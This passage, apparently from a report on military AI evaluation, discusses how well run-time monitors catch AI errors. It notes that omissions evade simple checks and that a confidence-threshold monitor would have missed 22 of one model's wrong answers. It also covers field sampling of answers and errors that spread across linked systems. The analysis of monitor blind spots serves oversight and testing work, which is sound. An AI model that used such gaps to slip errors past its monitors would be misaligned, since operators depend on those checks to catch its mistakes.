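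Run-time monitoring, in which software checks each output as it appears, can catch some errors that people miss. A simple program can confirm that every coordinate in a summary also occurs in the source. It is much harder for a program to detect that the summary left out a school mentioned in the source, and omissions are also the errors that people find hardest to notice.

Monitors that rely on a model's own confidence estimates are limited too. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. All were overconfident, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. In GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to questions with buried evidence, a monitor that flagged any stated confidence below 90 would have flagged five answers, four of them wrong, and missed the other 22 wrong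 answers. Operators would also need to understand the monitor, because an operator who assumes that unflagged answers are correct makes much the same mistake as in the school-bus case.

The remaining proposal is to keep testing in the field. A unit could save a random sample of requests and answers, have an analyst check them, and once a month ask operators to predict how well the model did on ten of them. The cases would be realistic, and the test would keep up with new versions and new uses. But it would take analysts' time, which is scarcest during a war. Its main weakness is that it finds failures only after they happen. That may be acceptable for a supply summary that someone can correct the next day. For choosing targets, continuous testing can supplement narrow permissions and testing before use, but it can't replace them.

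### When several systems interact

An operator may understand each of five systems and still not foresee what they will do together. If a recogniser mislabels a tractor as a tank, a route planner may send a convoy the long way round, and a language model may then report enemy armour on the main road. These three outputs look to the operator like separate pieces of evidence, though they all come from one mistake.

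DoD guidance lists emergent behaviour among the things to test during development. For tests of operators, this means including some scenarios in which one system's error spreads to the others, and asking operators where each piece of information came from. Updates make this harder, because if each of the five systems gets a new version every month at a different time, the crew faces a new combination 60 times a year. Testers can't try every combination, but they can record which systems send information to which others, and retest the crew when an update changes an output that another system uses.
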